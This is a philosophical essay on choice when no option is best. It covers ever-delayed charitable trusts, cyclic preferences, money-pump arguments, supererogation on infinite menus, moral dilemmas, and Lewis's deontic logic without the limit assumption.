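Leaving the decision to chance doesn't help him either. If he refuses each deal with probability 1/10, he is certain to leave Hell eventually, and on average he accepts 9 deals first. With probability 1/100, he accepts 99 on average. A smaller probability of refusing is always better, unless it is zero, in which case he never leaves.

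### Trusts and savers who keep waiting

Arntzenius and colleagues mention a realistic variant of these puzzles from Landesman's *When to terminate a charitable trust?* (1995), in which a trust's money earns compound interest while people go on needing help. Whatever closing date the founder picks, a later one might have let the trust help more people.

Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a hypothetical donor who has $100 million and can buy one person a year's relief from symptoms for $100. Spending everything now would help a million people. If the money earns 3 per cent a year after inflation, the donor could help 30,000 more people by waiting one year, or four million in total by waiting a little less than fifty years. Paying out a little each year doesn't avoid the difficulty, because each dollar spent would also have done more good later.

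Savers can do the same thing to themselves. Someone who earns 5 per cent on her savings and cares equally about every future year can make any splurge 5 per cent bigger by putting it off for a year. If she always puts it off, she never spends anything. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the indefinitely postponed splurge.

She can avoid this if extra spending matters less to her the more she already spends. Suppose that doubling her spending in a year makes another dollar that year worth only a quarter as much to her, and that she lives forever. A dollar moved to next year becomes $1.05, but moving it gains her nothing if next year's spending is already about 2.5 per cent higher. She then has a best plan, which is to spend about 2.4 per cent of her savings this year and raise her spending by about 2.5 per cent every year after. With a million dollars, she would spend about $24,000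 in the first year.

If doubling her spending only halves the value of another dollar, she has no best plan. She would stop gaining from moving money to later years only if her spending grew by 5 per cent a year, the rate at which untouched savings grow. Her savings can't sustain that growth for ever, however little she spends in the first year.

The donor's case is harder than the saver's, because treating the four-millionth patient does as much good as treating the first. Some other factor has to make further waiting no longer worthwhile.

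Caring less about the future may not be enough to justify ending the delay. According to *The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that depends on whether the money grows faster than the moral value of future benefits shrinks. If a benefit next year counts for 98 per cent of the same benefit now, waiting a year at a 3 per cent return is still better, since 1.03 × 0.98 is about 1.009.

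Some risk of loss may not be enough to end the delay either. If the trust has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything, each year's wait still multiplies the expected benefit by about 1.02. After 500 years the expected benefit would be about 17,000 times as large, although the chance that the trust still had any money would be below 1 per cent. But if the donor also discounts by 2 per cent, each year's wait multiplies the expected benefit by about 0.9993, and she should spend everything now. As long as the rates stay constant, and apart from an exact tie, the calculation supports either giving at once or waiting for ever, never a date in between.

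A date in between can be best if conditions change. The essay suggests that the fund might eventually have enough money to solve all the world's problems, unless the cost of solving them grows faster than the fund. In Dorf on Law's example, after about 425 years the fund's returns could treat eight billion people every year if the price stayed the same, so further growth would be useless. The essay notes that if the universe will eventually end, the donor must spend while there are still people to help, which limits the delay, though the limit may be extremely late.

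The return on waiting can't stay high for ever. Overcoming Bias' *Let Us Give To Future* describes a New York lawyer who in the 1930s left Hartwick College a trust that would not mature until 2936. At 3 per cent a year, a dollar becomes nearly $7 trillion in a thousand years. A fund that kept outgrowing the economy would eventually own everything in it, and could then grow only as fast as the economy did.

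Donors who care only about people alive when they decide face a different problem. In the essay's example, such a donor has money in 2017 that doubles every fifty years. He plans to spend it in 2067 on people who were alive in 2017. But in 2067 he also cares about everyone born since, and by the same reasoning he should wait until 2117. If he keeps postponing, the money eventually goes to people who didn't matter to him in 2017.

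The essay suggests that he legally bind himself in 2017 to spend the money in 2067. It also supposes that 1 per cent of the people alive in 2017 die each year, so half of them will be dead by 2067. If he can't direct the money to the survivors and only half of it reaches them, the doubled fund does them no more good than giving everything in 2017. The best date is then about 2045, which beats giving at once by only 6 per cent. He can still bind himself to that date, which is best by his 2017 standards, whereas every date Landesman's founder could bind the trust to is worse than a later one.

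### Do real foundations face this problem?

Charitable foundations have some reasons to hold on to their money that have little to do with helping more people later. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, argues that American tax law strongly encourages them to save, because their tax subsidies become more valuable the longer the assets stay unspent. But even a foundation that exists for ever can give money away along the way. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year, so one that earns 3 per cent after inflation and receives no new gifts will shrink in real terms.

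Jaag (2026), in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, separates how long a foundation lasts from how fast it spends, and asks when its founder should fix a closing date. In Jaag's model, a closing date prevents a later board from keeping the foundation open for the sake of jobs or prestige when it no longer does any good. Each additional year adds whatever good or harm the foundation does in that year, and also gives the early managers a reason to work harder, since their work will benefit the foundation for longer. The benefits of that early work fade, so if operating eventually does lasting harm, additional years stop being worthwhile and a finite closing date is best. Landesman's trust has no best closing date because each additional year lets it do more good.

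Jaag also shows that if the board shares the founder's aims, and nobody's earlier behaviour depends on the rule, leaving the board free to decide is at least as good as requiring it to continue, because the board can always do what the rule would have required. The proof covers a single future period, in which the board either continues or closes, so one of its two options is at least as good as the other. With Landesman's trust, however, leaving the trustees free to decide can be worse than binding them, even if they want exactly what the founder wanted. If they postpone payment whenever postponing would do more good, they will never pay out, and any fixed date would have been better.

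## Are cycles and endless improvement the same problem?

Landesman's trustees can always find a better closing date, and so can the tenant with flats, although she has only three to choose from. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes how an agent can start from any option in a cycle, move to a better option at each step, and return to where she started. She can then go round again, so if repeats count, the tenant also has an endless series of improvements: C, B, A, C, B, A and so on.

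Cycles and endless improvement both produce an *endless ascent*, an endless series in which each option beats the one before and options may repeat. Every non-empty set of options has a maximal option exactly when the ranking contains no endless ascent. If there is an endless ascent, the set of its members has no maximal option, because each member loses to the next. Conversely, if some non-empty set has no maximal option, we can always move from one option in it to a better one, which produces an endless ascent.

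Moving forever from each option to one that beats it relies on dependent choice, a set theory axiom that allows an endless series of picks where each depends on the last. This axiom is weaker than the full axiom of choice. We don't need it if the options are numbered, because we can always move to the lowest-numbered option that beats the current one.

When every option is worse than another, an agent can keep moving to a better option forever. If the set of options is finite, the agent must eventually return to an earlier option, so the ranking contains a cycle. If the ranking is transitive, the agent can never return, and each new option is better than all the earlier ones. Cycles and endless improvement are the same problem if we ask only whether a maximal option exists, but an agent might still need to respond to them differently.

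### Cycles that close only in the limit

Eve's case is even more like a cycle. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek call a ranking *transfinitely intransitive* if some series of options improves at every step but converges on an option worse than the first. Convergence here requires a notion of which options are near one another.

Suppose Eve must either take the first n pieces, for some n, or take them all. Taking only the first piece is better than taking them all, taking the first two is better still, and so on. These collections get closer and closer to the whole apple, the option she started from, but reach it only in the limit, whereas the tenant is back in her first flat after three moves.

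A sudden drop in value isn't enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that utilities represent the ranking, that we can measure distances between options, and that the utilities near each option approach some limit. Bartha, Barker and Hájek prove that the ranking is then transfinitely intransitive exactly when some option x meets two conditions:

- x is worth less than the value that the options near it approach.
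- However close to x we look, some other option there is also worth less than that value.

The whole apple meets both conditions. With Meacham's values, it is worth −9, while the finite collections near it are all worth less than 1 but approach 1 in value. By contrast, a dial running from 0 to 1 might have settings that are all worth 10 except 1, which is worth nothing. Setting 1 meets the first condition but not the second, because every setting near it is already worth 10. No series of improvements leads towards it, and all the other settings are tied for best.

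Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, traces this family of ideas to a 1959 work by Gillies, and argues that we should reject some of these infinite cycles for the same reasons as finite ones. His main example comes from population ethics. Suppose a theory implies that adding a man called Zeno to the world would be an improvement, although his life would be bad, and worse the longer it lasted. Kowalczyk thinks average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, might imply this in some cases. Cutting Zeno's life from 80 years to 40 would be better for him and no worse for anyone else, as would cutting it to 20, then 10, and so on. These outcomes approach one in which he never exists, but the theory ranks that outcome below all of them.

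This set of outcomes is compact but has no maximal option, because the ranking isn't continuous. Kowalczyk takes this as a reason to reject the theory. Eve's ranking has the same form but is much harder to reject, since she has good reason to prefer half an apple in the Garden to a whole one outside it.

### Can someone exploit both kinds of agent?

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave the agent worse off. Philosophers often use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less.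 But he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each of the three swaps, so he ends up with his original offer and $60 less.

The professor can avoid this by looking ahead. He knows that if he becomes an associate professor, he will pay to swap back to the full professorship. So the second swap would lead him back to his original job with less money. He would rather remain an assistant professor, so he stops after the first swap.

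Gustafsson replies with a version that works even on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to let the professor pay $20 and leave with the full professorship. If he refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship. If he refuses that too, he can choose either the assistant professorship or his original full professorship for free.

At the last stage he would choose the assistant professorship. At the second stage he knows that refusing would make him an assistant professor, so he would accept the associate professorship. At the first stage, refusing would therefore make him an associate professor, and he prefers the full professorship even with $20 less. So he pays to keep the full professorship, although he could have kept it for free by refusing every swap. Paying ends the dealings, so the argument doesn't need to assume that he would keep trusting his own rationality after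 making an irrational choice.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out that agents like Eve are open to money pumps too, although their preferences have no obvious defect. With Meacham's values, a pump could start with Eve planning to take every piece. For a fee worth 1/4, a trader replaces this plan with one to take only piece 1. He then offers to add piece 2 for 1/8, piece 3 for 1/16, and so on, making all his offers within two minutes. Each of these later fees is half of what the new piece is worth, so each trade looks good. But every added piece stays in the plan, so at the end Eve is again due to take every piece and has paid fees worth 1/2.

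Eve's ranking is complete and transitive, so it seems wrong to call it irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek consider whether binding or further deliberation could protect agents like her. They conclude that if such solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because a rational agent could also be exploited.

Gustafsson's answer uses a case in which an exploiter offers an agent more and more money. The agent can refuse any offer and leave with her winnings, but if she accepts every offer, she must return everything and pay extra. Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first offer, she could then predict that she would accept all the later ones. Accepting would lead to a loss and refusing would not, so she should refuse, which contradicts the assumption. A more cautious version of this argument shows that rationality doesn't even permit her to accept every offer.

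This doesn't tell her when to stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should leave at once with what she already had. If she planned to stop after some number of offers, he argues, the number would be arbitrary, and when she reached it she would no longer see a good reason to stop. By leaving at once, she gives up a sure gain. He therefore grants that money-pump arguments would prove too much if they treated this as a sign of irrationality, and says they should rely only on exploitation.

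But his proof works only if a refusal ends the offers, which it doesn't in the original version of Satan's apple. Suppose Satan charges a fee for each piece, again worth half as much as the piece. Buying piece n then benefits Eve by 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ whatever she does about the others. So even if rationality requires her to buy all the later pieces, she should still buy piece 1, and there is no contradiction. She ends up at −9.5, although she could have stayed in the Garden by buying nothing. Gustafsson's defence therefore works for Donald if a refusal ends his offers, but not for Eve when her choices don't affect one another.

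Kowalczyk uses a money pump with only two steps. The agent picks any option, and the exploiter then offers to swap it for one that beats it, for a small fee. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to swap whichever option she picked, although she could have picked the better one for free. Likewise, whatever lifespan the agent picks for Zeno, including none at all, she will pay to switch to a better outcome.

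However, the same scheme works on someone naming a number of good days. If she names 10, she would give up half a day to have 11, although she could have named 11 at the start. She still gains 10.5 days overall. The same is true of every other number she could name, with the totals changed to match. Kowalczyk applies his argument only to compact sets, where he thinks it reasonable to demand that some initial choice be permissible. That restriction excludes the person naming a number, but it also shows that the pump alone doesn't make a ranking irrational, since wanting more good days is not a mistake.

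In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath attacks money-pump arguments without using infinity. Suppose an agent prefers x to y but is indifferent between x and z, and between y and z. She would pay a dollar to swap y for x, then accept 25 cents to swap x for z and another 25 cents to swap z for y. She would end up with y again and 50 cents less. But x and z are both best options, since each is at least as good as everything else available, and Jitendranath thinks choosing a best option is obviously rational. Gustafsson would probably not be convinced, because he also uses money pumps to defend a form of transitivity that rules out these preferences.

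### Where the two cases differ

A utility function can represent an improving sequence but not a cycle. If the sequence is x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, we can give xₙ the value n, and better options will have higher values. The tenant's ranking would require A's value to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's, which is impossible. The tenant therefore has no expected utilities to compare and no supremum to approach.

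Removing an option can also solve the problem for the tenant. If someone else rents flat A, B is the best flat left, because it beats C. If B goes, C is best, and if C goes, A is best. In an endlessly improving sequence, removing options, even infinitely many, doesn't help as long as infinitely many remain, because each remaining option still loses to a later one.

Reversing the ranking also affects cycles and endless improvement differently. If the tenant reverses her preference between every pair of flats, she still has a cycle and no best flat. But if someone starts to prefer fewer good days to more, the smallest number she can name becomes the best one. Kowalczyk finds the same difference in Zeno's case. Suppose his life is good and gets better the longer it lasts, but a theory implies that adding him makes the world worse. Each time his life is shortened, the outcome gets worse, yet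 the theory ranks the outcome these approach, in which he never exists, above all of them. This ranking is just as odd as the original, but it has a best option.

The cases also differ in whether there is a smallest group of options that beats everything else. Suppose the tenant's list also includes flats D and E, and that A, B and C each beat both. Then the smallest non-empty group whose members all beat everything outside it is the whole cycle, {A, B, C}. She can ignore the other flats, even though she can't yet choose among these three. With the numbers, the group from 10 upwards beats everything outside it, but so does the group from 11 upwards, and so on. No such group is the smallest, and no number belongs to all of them. The person naming a number can therefore rule out any number as too low, but she can never reach a final shortlist.

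### Going beyond duty on a dial and in a cycle

Muñoz shows how this difference can affect moral theory. An act is *supererogatory* if it goes beyond what duty requires, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. Philosophers usually define supererogation in one of two ways. On the *better-than definition*, a supererogatory act is permissible and better than some permissible alternative. On the *minimum definition*, it is permissible and incompatible with doing the moral minimum, which is roughly the least good a person may permissibly do. Both definitions correctly count donating a kidney as supererogatory, because keeping it is permissible but less good.

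Muñoz separates cycles from endless improvement by imagining a Tradeoff Dial that can be set to any number above 0, up to and including 1. If the person setting it chooses x, she suffers x days of serious pain, and a stranger, Ingrid, is spared 2x days of even worse pain. The person setting the dial has a right not to suffer for Ingrid, so every setting is permissible. A setting of 0.6 is better than 0.5, which is better than 0.4. Muñoz concludes that every setting is supererogatory, since each does more for Ingrid than infinitely many other permissible settings.

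The better-than definition gives this result, but the minimum definition doesn't, because there is no lowest setting above 0. Defining the minimum as any setting above 0 wouldn't help, because every such setting would meet the minimum and none would go beyond it. Muñoz admits that his verdict is strange, since it implies that someone who turns the dial from 0.5 down to 0.00000001 out of selfishness is still going beyond her duty.

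Muñoz's other case is a cycle. Someone must donate $20 to one of 26 charities, named A to Z. Donating to A is better than donating to B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, but Z is better than A. Even if such cycles are impossible, he thinks we can still reason about what would follow from them.

He supports the cycle with a *spectrum argument*, in which many small changes each seem to be an improvement but together seem to make things worse. Charity Z gives 10 people 260 units of benefit each. Charity Y gives 20 people 250 units each, which seems better because the total is much larger and each person gets only slightly less. Each charity from there to A is meant to offer a larger total and a smaller benefit per person. Charity A gives 260 people only 10 units each, which seems worse than Z's large benefits to a few people.

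With these numbers, the total can't rise at every step from Z to A, because A and Z both provide 2,600 units. Increasing the total by 10 per cent at each step would fix this, and Charity A would give 10 units each to about 2,800 people. Whether the steps form a cycle is then a matter of moral judgement.

In this case, Muñoz thinks that no donation is supererogatory. A donor who keeps moving to a better charity, from Z to Y to X, will eventually reach A, which is worse than Z. The minimum definition gives the same result, because there is no worst charity and every choice is compatible with the general minimum of donating to some charity. But the better-than definition counts all 26 donations as supererogatory, because each is better than a permissible alternative.

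One could change the better-than definition so that being better than an option doesn't count if the two are in a cycle together. But suppose the donor can also choose A+, giving to A and doing a little volunteering for it. A+ is better than A but still worse than Z, so it is in a cycle with A. The changed definition wouldn't count A+ as supererogatory, even though it is a more generous version of A.

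Muñoz's solution is to compare each option with the whole menu. On his definition, a permissible option x is supererogatory if there is some permissible option y such that:

- x beats y.
- x beats everything that y beats.
- Anything that beats x also beats y.

This definition correctly counts A+ as supererogatory because of how it compares with A. It also counts every setting of the Tradeoff Dial, since a higher setting beats everything that a lower one beats. If only neighbouring charities are comparable, it counts none of the original 26. For example, A beats B but doesn't qualify, because B beats C and A doesn't. The result can change if more pairs are comparable. If A also beats C and B also beats D, then giving to B is supererogatory, because B is better than C in every way the definition requires.

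He also considers repairing the minimum definition by replacing the single minimum with a cutoff that can vary by option. This works for the dial, but in the cycle it can count every donation as supererogatory, so he prefers his other solution.

Unlike naming a number, the Tradeoff Dial has a best setting, 1, but no worst one. Suppose John may save any number of people from starvation, as long as he saves at least one. He has no best option, but saving one person is the minimum, and both original definitions count saving more as supererogatory. So the minimum definition fails on the dial because the options get worse, not better, without end. A cycle has neither a best option nor a worst one.

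### Treating a cycle as a tie

Jitendranath argues that a cycle doesn't make a choice hard, meaning that it doesn't leave the agent without a rationally justified option. If the best available group of options forms a cycle, he says, the agent should treat them as equally good and pick any of them. The tenant could sign for any of her three flats. Formally, one option ranks at least as high as another whenever a finite chain of comparisons leads from the first to the second, and the agent chooses from the top of the resulting ranking.

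He supports the rule with a principle about adding options to a menu. If someone could justifiably choose economics from among the social sciences, and could justifiably choose philosophy over economics, then she could justifiably choose philosophy from a menu of all these subjects. This principle gives his result for the flats. The tenant may choose B from a menu of B and C, and may choose A over B, so she may choose A from all three. By the same reasoning, she may choose B or C. Jitendranath's proof for finite menus in general also assumes that best options are justified, and that an option justified on two separate menus is justified on the combined menu.

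He thinks incomparability is different. In Sophie's Choice, a Nazi guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. If she can't rank the two outcomes, both are maximal, and on Sen's view she may choose either. Jitendranath objects that this would mean she doesn't face a hard choice, when hers is one of the clearest examples of a hard choice.

Jitendranath also has a more general argument. Suppose a choice from some menu isn't hard, and neither is choosing between a new option and any option the agent might have chosen from that menu. He argues that adding the new option then can't make the choice hard. Every menu of one or two options has a maximal option. So if having a maximal option always prevented a choice from being hard, we could build up any finite menu one option at a time without ever reaching a hard choice. Since he thinks hard choices exist, he rejects Sen's view.

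A defender of Sen could reply that Sophie's choice is terrible but she would still be justified in saving either child. Her choice may seem hard to us because she loses the other child whichever one she saves.

Jitendranath's rule for cycles also has a problem. Suppose the professor can choose directly among his three contracts and a fourth, the full professorship with a $20 fee. He prefers the fourth contract to the associate professorship, the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship without the fee, which he prefers to the same job with the fee. All four contracts are therefore in the same cycle, and the rule allows him to choose the one with the fee, although he could have the same job without paying. The principle about adding options leads to the same result. He may choose the associate professorship from the original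 three, and he may choose the contract with the fee over the associate professorship, so he may choose the contract with the fee from all four.

Gustafsson discusses a rule that avoids this. The rule forbids an option if another available option beats both it and everything it beats. The full professorship with the fee beats only the associate professorship. The full professorship without the fee beats both, so the rule forbids the contract with the fee and permits the other three. The rule resembles Muñoz's definition, since both depend on whether one option improves on another in comparison with the whole menu.

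### Which answers carry over?

Neither rule helps someone naming a number. Her ranking is already transitive, so adding chains of comparisons creates no ties, and Jitendranath's rule selects nothing. Gustafsson's rule forbids every number, because n + 1 beats n and everything that n beats. Both rules work for the tenant because moving to a better flat always makes some other comparison worse, whereas each step in an improving sequence is an improvement in every comparison.

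Another answer that works only for cycles is to reconsider the ranking. Instead of preferring whichever of two flats wins on more of rent, size and quiet, the tenant could decide how much each one matters to her and give every flat a total score. She would then have a best flat, or a tie for best. To get a best number this way, the person naming a number would have to stop caring about additional good days at some point, and the lack of a best number is not by itself a reason to do that.

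Accepting a small loss can work in both cases if the agent can say how much better one option is than another. If the professor would never pay more than $20 to swap one contract for another, he can choose any of them and know that no alternative is better by more than $20. Someone naming a number can also keep her loss small if the rewards are bounded, but not if they grow without limit.

Binding also works in both cases. The professor can commit to refusing all swaps, just as Eve could commit to a finite number of pieces, but neither learns from this which commitment to make. Gustafsson objects that the power to bind oneself is an option the original problem didn't include, and that the agent won't want to buy it if an exploiter charges enough. This resembles Meacham's objection to using binding to excuse Eve's ruin, and it applies equally to the professor.

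The answer that carries over most directly is that an agent may permissibly choose an option even when a better one is available. Otherwise, the tenant would do wrong whichever flat she chose, and someone naming a number of good days would do wrong whatever number they named.

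## Is any choice permissible when none is best?

Some philosophers accept that a person can be in the wrong whatever she chooses. In 1989 Michael Slote described an immortal wine lover who must pick a finite number of bottles to last for ever. He suggested that this might be a rational dilemma, in which a person can't avoid choosing irrationally. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, argues that people can also face moral dilemmas, in which they can't avoid acting wrongly.

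### A duty to do better, whatever one does

Killoren calls a situation a *moral knot* if someone can't satisfy all of her absolute moral obligations, meaning those that weightier duties can't override. Suppose Jen has an absolute obligation to give $200 to each of three people, but has only $400. She can pay any two of them, but not all three.

His main example is Jove, an all-powerful being who must create some world. For every world he could create, there is a better one. Killoren's argument has three premises:

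- If someone has a very strong moral reason to do something, and no reason to do otherwise, then she has an absolute obligation to do it.
- For any world, Jove has a very strong moral reason to create a better one.
- For any world, Jove has no reason against creating a better one.

It follows that for every world, Jove has an obligation to create a better one. Whichever world he creates, he breaks infinitely many of these obligations.

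The second premise depends on how much better the alternatives are. If Jove is about to create a trillion happy people, he could create ten trillion instead, and nine trillion more happy lives seem to give him a strong reason to do so. But if the value of worlds only approached some limit, Jove could get so close to it that he had little reason to do better. Killoren accepts that his premise would then probably be false, so his knot requires that a much better option always be available.

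The third premise is about creating *some* better world, not any particular one. A particular better world might lack something valuable. One without pain, for example, gives nobody an opportunity for courage. But Killoren thinks Jove can always find another world that keeps all the existing goods and adds more.

One could object that Jove has a reason against creating each world, since a better one is always available, and so has a reason against creating any world at all. Killoren replies that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, and Jove can't avoid creating a world.

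The usual objection to dilemmas is that *ought implies can*, meaning that a person is obligated to do something only if she can do it. Jove can meet each of his obligations, because for any world he can create a better one. He can even meet any finite number of them together, by creating a world better than all the worlds in question. His obligations would violate the principle only if they combined into a single obligation to create a world better than every world, and Killoren's argument doesn't require them to combine.

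A stronger principle, that a person can always avoid doing wrong, does rule out moral knots. Anyone who accepts it has to reject one of the premises, most naturally the first. Killoren defends that premise by saying that if any pattern of reasons is enough to create an obligation, this one should be. That sounds right for ordinary choices, where a person can meet all such obligations by taking the best option, but it may not hold when there is no best option. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly criticize Satan's advice to Eve for relying on reasoning that works for finite choices but not necessarily for infinite ones.

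Killoren suggests that someone designing a moral code might include the premise as a rule anyway, because it gives good guidance in almost every real situation. But the designer could keep that guidance and add an exception for cases where nobody could comply fully.

Killoren also considers the theory that our obligations consist in what an ideal adviser would tell us to do. The adviser probably wouldn't recommend any particular world to Jove, so Killoren infers that Jove has no obligations on this theory, and he counts this against it. The inference seems too quick, because an adviser who had no particular world to recommend could still tell Jove not to create a world full of misery.

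Even if every choice is wrong, some choices can be worse than others. Suppose someone must name a number of good days and, for each number n, has a duty to name more than n. If she names a million, she breaks the duty to name more than a million and the duties for all larger numbers. If she names 1, she breaks all of those and 999,999 others. Both totals are infinite, but naming 1 is clearly the worse violation.

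### Ranking choices without calling any of them rational

Arntzenius and colleagues think that when there is no best option, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. In their example, God lets someone choose to live for any finite length of time. They suggest that we rank the choices instead of asking which one is rational without qualification. Asking for one year is better than asking for none, two is better still, and so on.

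If the value of a longer life is bounded, they think we can also give her the vague advice to pick a large number. Suppose each year is worth 1 per cent less to her than the year before, and the values of all the years add up to 1. A hundred years are then worth about 0.63, and a thousand years about 0.99996. She can't choose the best lifespan, but after the first thousand years she has almost nothing left to gain.

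If every year is worth the same to her, "pick a large number" is no clearer than "almost maximize". Arntzenius and colleagues say that any threshold for a large enough number would then be arbitrary.

The ranking view and the dilemma view can agree about the order of the choices, but they disagree about whether all of the choices are irrational. The answer may depend on whether "rational" works like "tall" or like "full". A woman can be tall even though someone else is taller, but a glass isn't full if it could hold more water. If "rational" is like "full", no choice of lifespan is rational. If it is like "tall", some choices might be, but we need a standard for deciding which.

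*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, a forum post, concludes that we shouldn't assume a perfectly rational agent is possible without showing that the problem allows for one. A problem with finitely many options, each with finite utility, would allow for one, and some problems with infinitely many options might too.

The ranking view avoids an implausible verdict, but it gives the chooser little help. She already knew that two years were better than one. She wanted to know whether she could reasonably stop at some number, and she can't work that out from the ranking alone.

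### Picking a number

Perhaps someone choosing a lifespan may simply pick one. Arntzenius and colleagues ask what would cause someone to ask for one lifespan rather than another, and answer that we already know such choices are possible, since Buridan's ass would go to one of two equally attractive bales of hay rather than starve.

This explains how she could end up naming a number, but it doesn't show that naming it is permissible. The donkey has no reason to prefer the other bale, but someone who names 10 has a reason to prefer 11 and a stronger reason to prefer a million.

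If having no best number made every number permissible, she could permissibly name 1. That is hard to accept, because she would get 999,999 fewer days than if she named a million, and gain nothing in return. But we can't forbid 1 merely because another number is much better, since some number is also much better than a million.

It seems reasonable to assume that if she may name some number, she may also name any larger one, because larger numbers bring more good days and have no drawbacks. There are then only three possibilities. She may name no number, she may name any number, or there is a smallest number k, greater than 1, that she may name. Anyone who forbids 1 but permits some other number must therefore accept that she may name k but not k − 1, although they differ by only one good day.

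In a bounded case, we can at least explain why such a threshold might be reasonable. If naming n is worth 1 − 1/n, and she may fall short of the supremum by no more than a thousandth, then the threshold k is 1,000. Someone could choose a different margin, but any margin limits how much she gives up. When each day is worth the same, no threshold limits how much she gives up.

Picking at random doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Killoren points out that Jove has no best way of choosing a world, just as he has no best world to choose. He could pick at random from all the worlds, or only from those above some cut-off, but there is always a higher cut-off he could use. Likewise, someone naming a number could toss a coin until it lands tails and name the number of tosses, but she would do better to name a million times that number, and better still a billion times.

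She also can't give every whole number the same chance under the standard rules of probability, which require the chances to add up to 1. They would add up to zero if each were zero, and to more than 1 if each were the same positive number.

Arntzenius and colleagues consider giving each number an infinitesimal chance, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In their story, the angel Gabriel thinks that God is equally likely to choose any of infinitely many planets. Satan offers him a bet on each one. The bet on planet n loses Gabriel $2 if God chooses that planet and wins him 1/2ⁿ dollars otherwise. Each bet looks good to him, but if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one and win less than $1 in total on the others. Arntzenius and colleagues don't think this makes his beliefs irrational, because a series of infinitely many decisions can ruin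 a rational agent.

If such a lottery were possible, she would be extremely unlikely to name 1 or any other number below a trillion. But she would still do better to double whatever number it gave her.

### Duties without a best option

We can't say that a person ought to do whatever she does in every best option if there are no best options. Everything would then meet this definition trivially, so she would be obliged to do contradictory things. If we added that there must be at least one best option, she would have no obligations at all.

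Muñoz illustrates the problem with the dial that brings disaster at 0 and 1 and, in between, better results the higher it is set. He calls it the Deontic Dial and credits it to Blake Barley. The definition doesn't even imply that someone ought to avoid 0 and 1, although that is the one thing she obviously ought to do.

The *limit assumption* rules out such cases by excluding endless series of better and better options. Parent distinguishes four versions of it in *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, partly because logicians can define obligations by either best or maximal options. Someone naming a number has neither a best option nor a maximal one.

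The philosopher David Lewis found a rule that doesn't need the assumption, in a 1974 paper on the logic of obligation reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis, 2000). Applied to a person's options, the rule is that she ought to do p if some option satisfies p and so does every option at least as good as it.

On the Deontic Dial, every setting at least as good as 0.5 lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the person setting the dial ought to choose a setting in that range. She also ought to choose one above 0.9, one above 0.99, and so on. The only setting that meets all of these further duties is 1, which brings disaster. Trying to do better than every setting between the ends would be the same kind of mistake as Eve's taking the whole apple.

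Suppose someone must name a number, and larger numbers are better. For any n, the number n + 1 and every number at least as good are greater than n, so she ought to name a number greater than n. She can meet each of these duties on its own, but not all of them together, because if she names k, she breaks the duty to name a number greater than k. Lewis gives an example with the same structure and explains that without the limit assumption, it may be impossible for everything to be as it ought to be.

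In a complete and transitive ranking, finitely many of these duties never conflict. If p holds from one option upwards and q holds from another option upwards, then both hold from the better of the two upwards. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of duties, but with infinitely many there may be no option from which they all hold. *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon 2011) describes related cases in which an agent must act in a certain way at each point of an infinite series, but is not required to act that way at all of them.

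The rule can also produce conflicting obligations when the ranking is incomplete. Ashraf can't rank saving Nineveh against saving a thousand people. The only option at least as good as saving Nineveh is saving Nineveh, so under the rule he ought to do that. By the same reasoning he ought to save the people, and he can't do both. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, studies rankings that need not have a best option. He proves that standard deontic logic, which doesn't allow conflicting obligations, is exactly the logic of complete and transitive rankings. If we allow any ranking, we get a weaker logic that allows them.

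Lewis's rule works well for conditional duties. His example is that you ought not to be robbed, but given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. We find such a duty by applying the rule only to options in which the condition holds. So given that someone will name a number no greater than 100, she ought to name 100.

The rule has stranger results for permissions. Lewis treats an act as permissible unless one ought not to do it. For any number k, the number k + 1 and everything better than it are different from k, so she ought not to name k. The rule therefore forbids every particular number, but it still permits her to name an even number, because there are always larger even numbers.

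Christoph Fehige's case shows how severe this is. Whatever number John says, that many people are relieved of starvation, yet Lewis's rule forbids him to say "a billion" just as it forbids him to say "one". Lewis's rule is still better than the definition in terms of best options, which doesn't even require him to speak. Muñoz reports that philosophers have debated such cases since the 1960s without a clear winner, and quotes Fehige's remark that all accounts of what to do when there is no best option have flaws.

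Lewis offers another reading of the rule that makes its verdicts less puzzling. Suppose there are many acceptable places to draw a line between ideal and non-ideal options, some stricter than others. A person then ought to do p if there is an acceptable line such that every option above it satisfies p. If we draw the line just above n, she ought to name a number greater than n. The duties conflict because they come from different lines. If she used only one line, say at a million, she could meet her duty by naming any number above it, but the rule doesn't specify which line to use.

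### How far beyond duty?

The lack of a worst permissible option causes a similar problem for praise. On Muñoz's Tradeoff Dial, where someone accepts pain to spare Ingrid even more pain, every setting is permissible and there is no lowest one. Smith (2023), in *Can a single account of supererogation handle both finite and infinite cases?*, argues that no existing account of going beyond duty works for both this dial and ordinary finite choices.

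Smith thinks a good account must also measure how *far* beyond duty an act goes. When there are finitely many options, she compares the good the act does with the least good the person could permissibly have done, and the person's sacrifice with the smallest they could permissibly have made. The greater the total extra good and extra sacrifice, the further the act goes beyond duty. This doesn't work on the Tradeoff Dial, where neither minimum exists.

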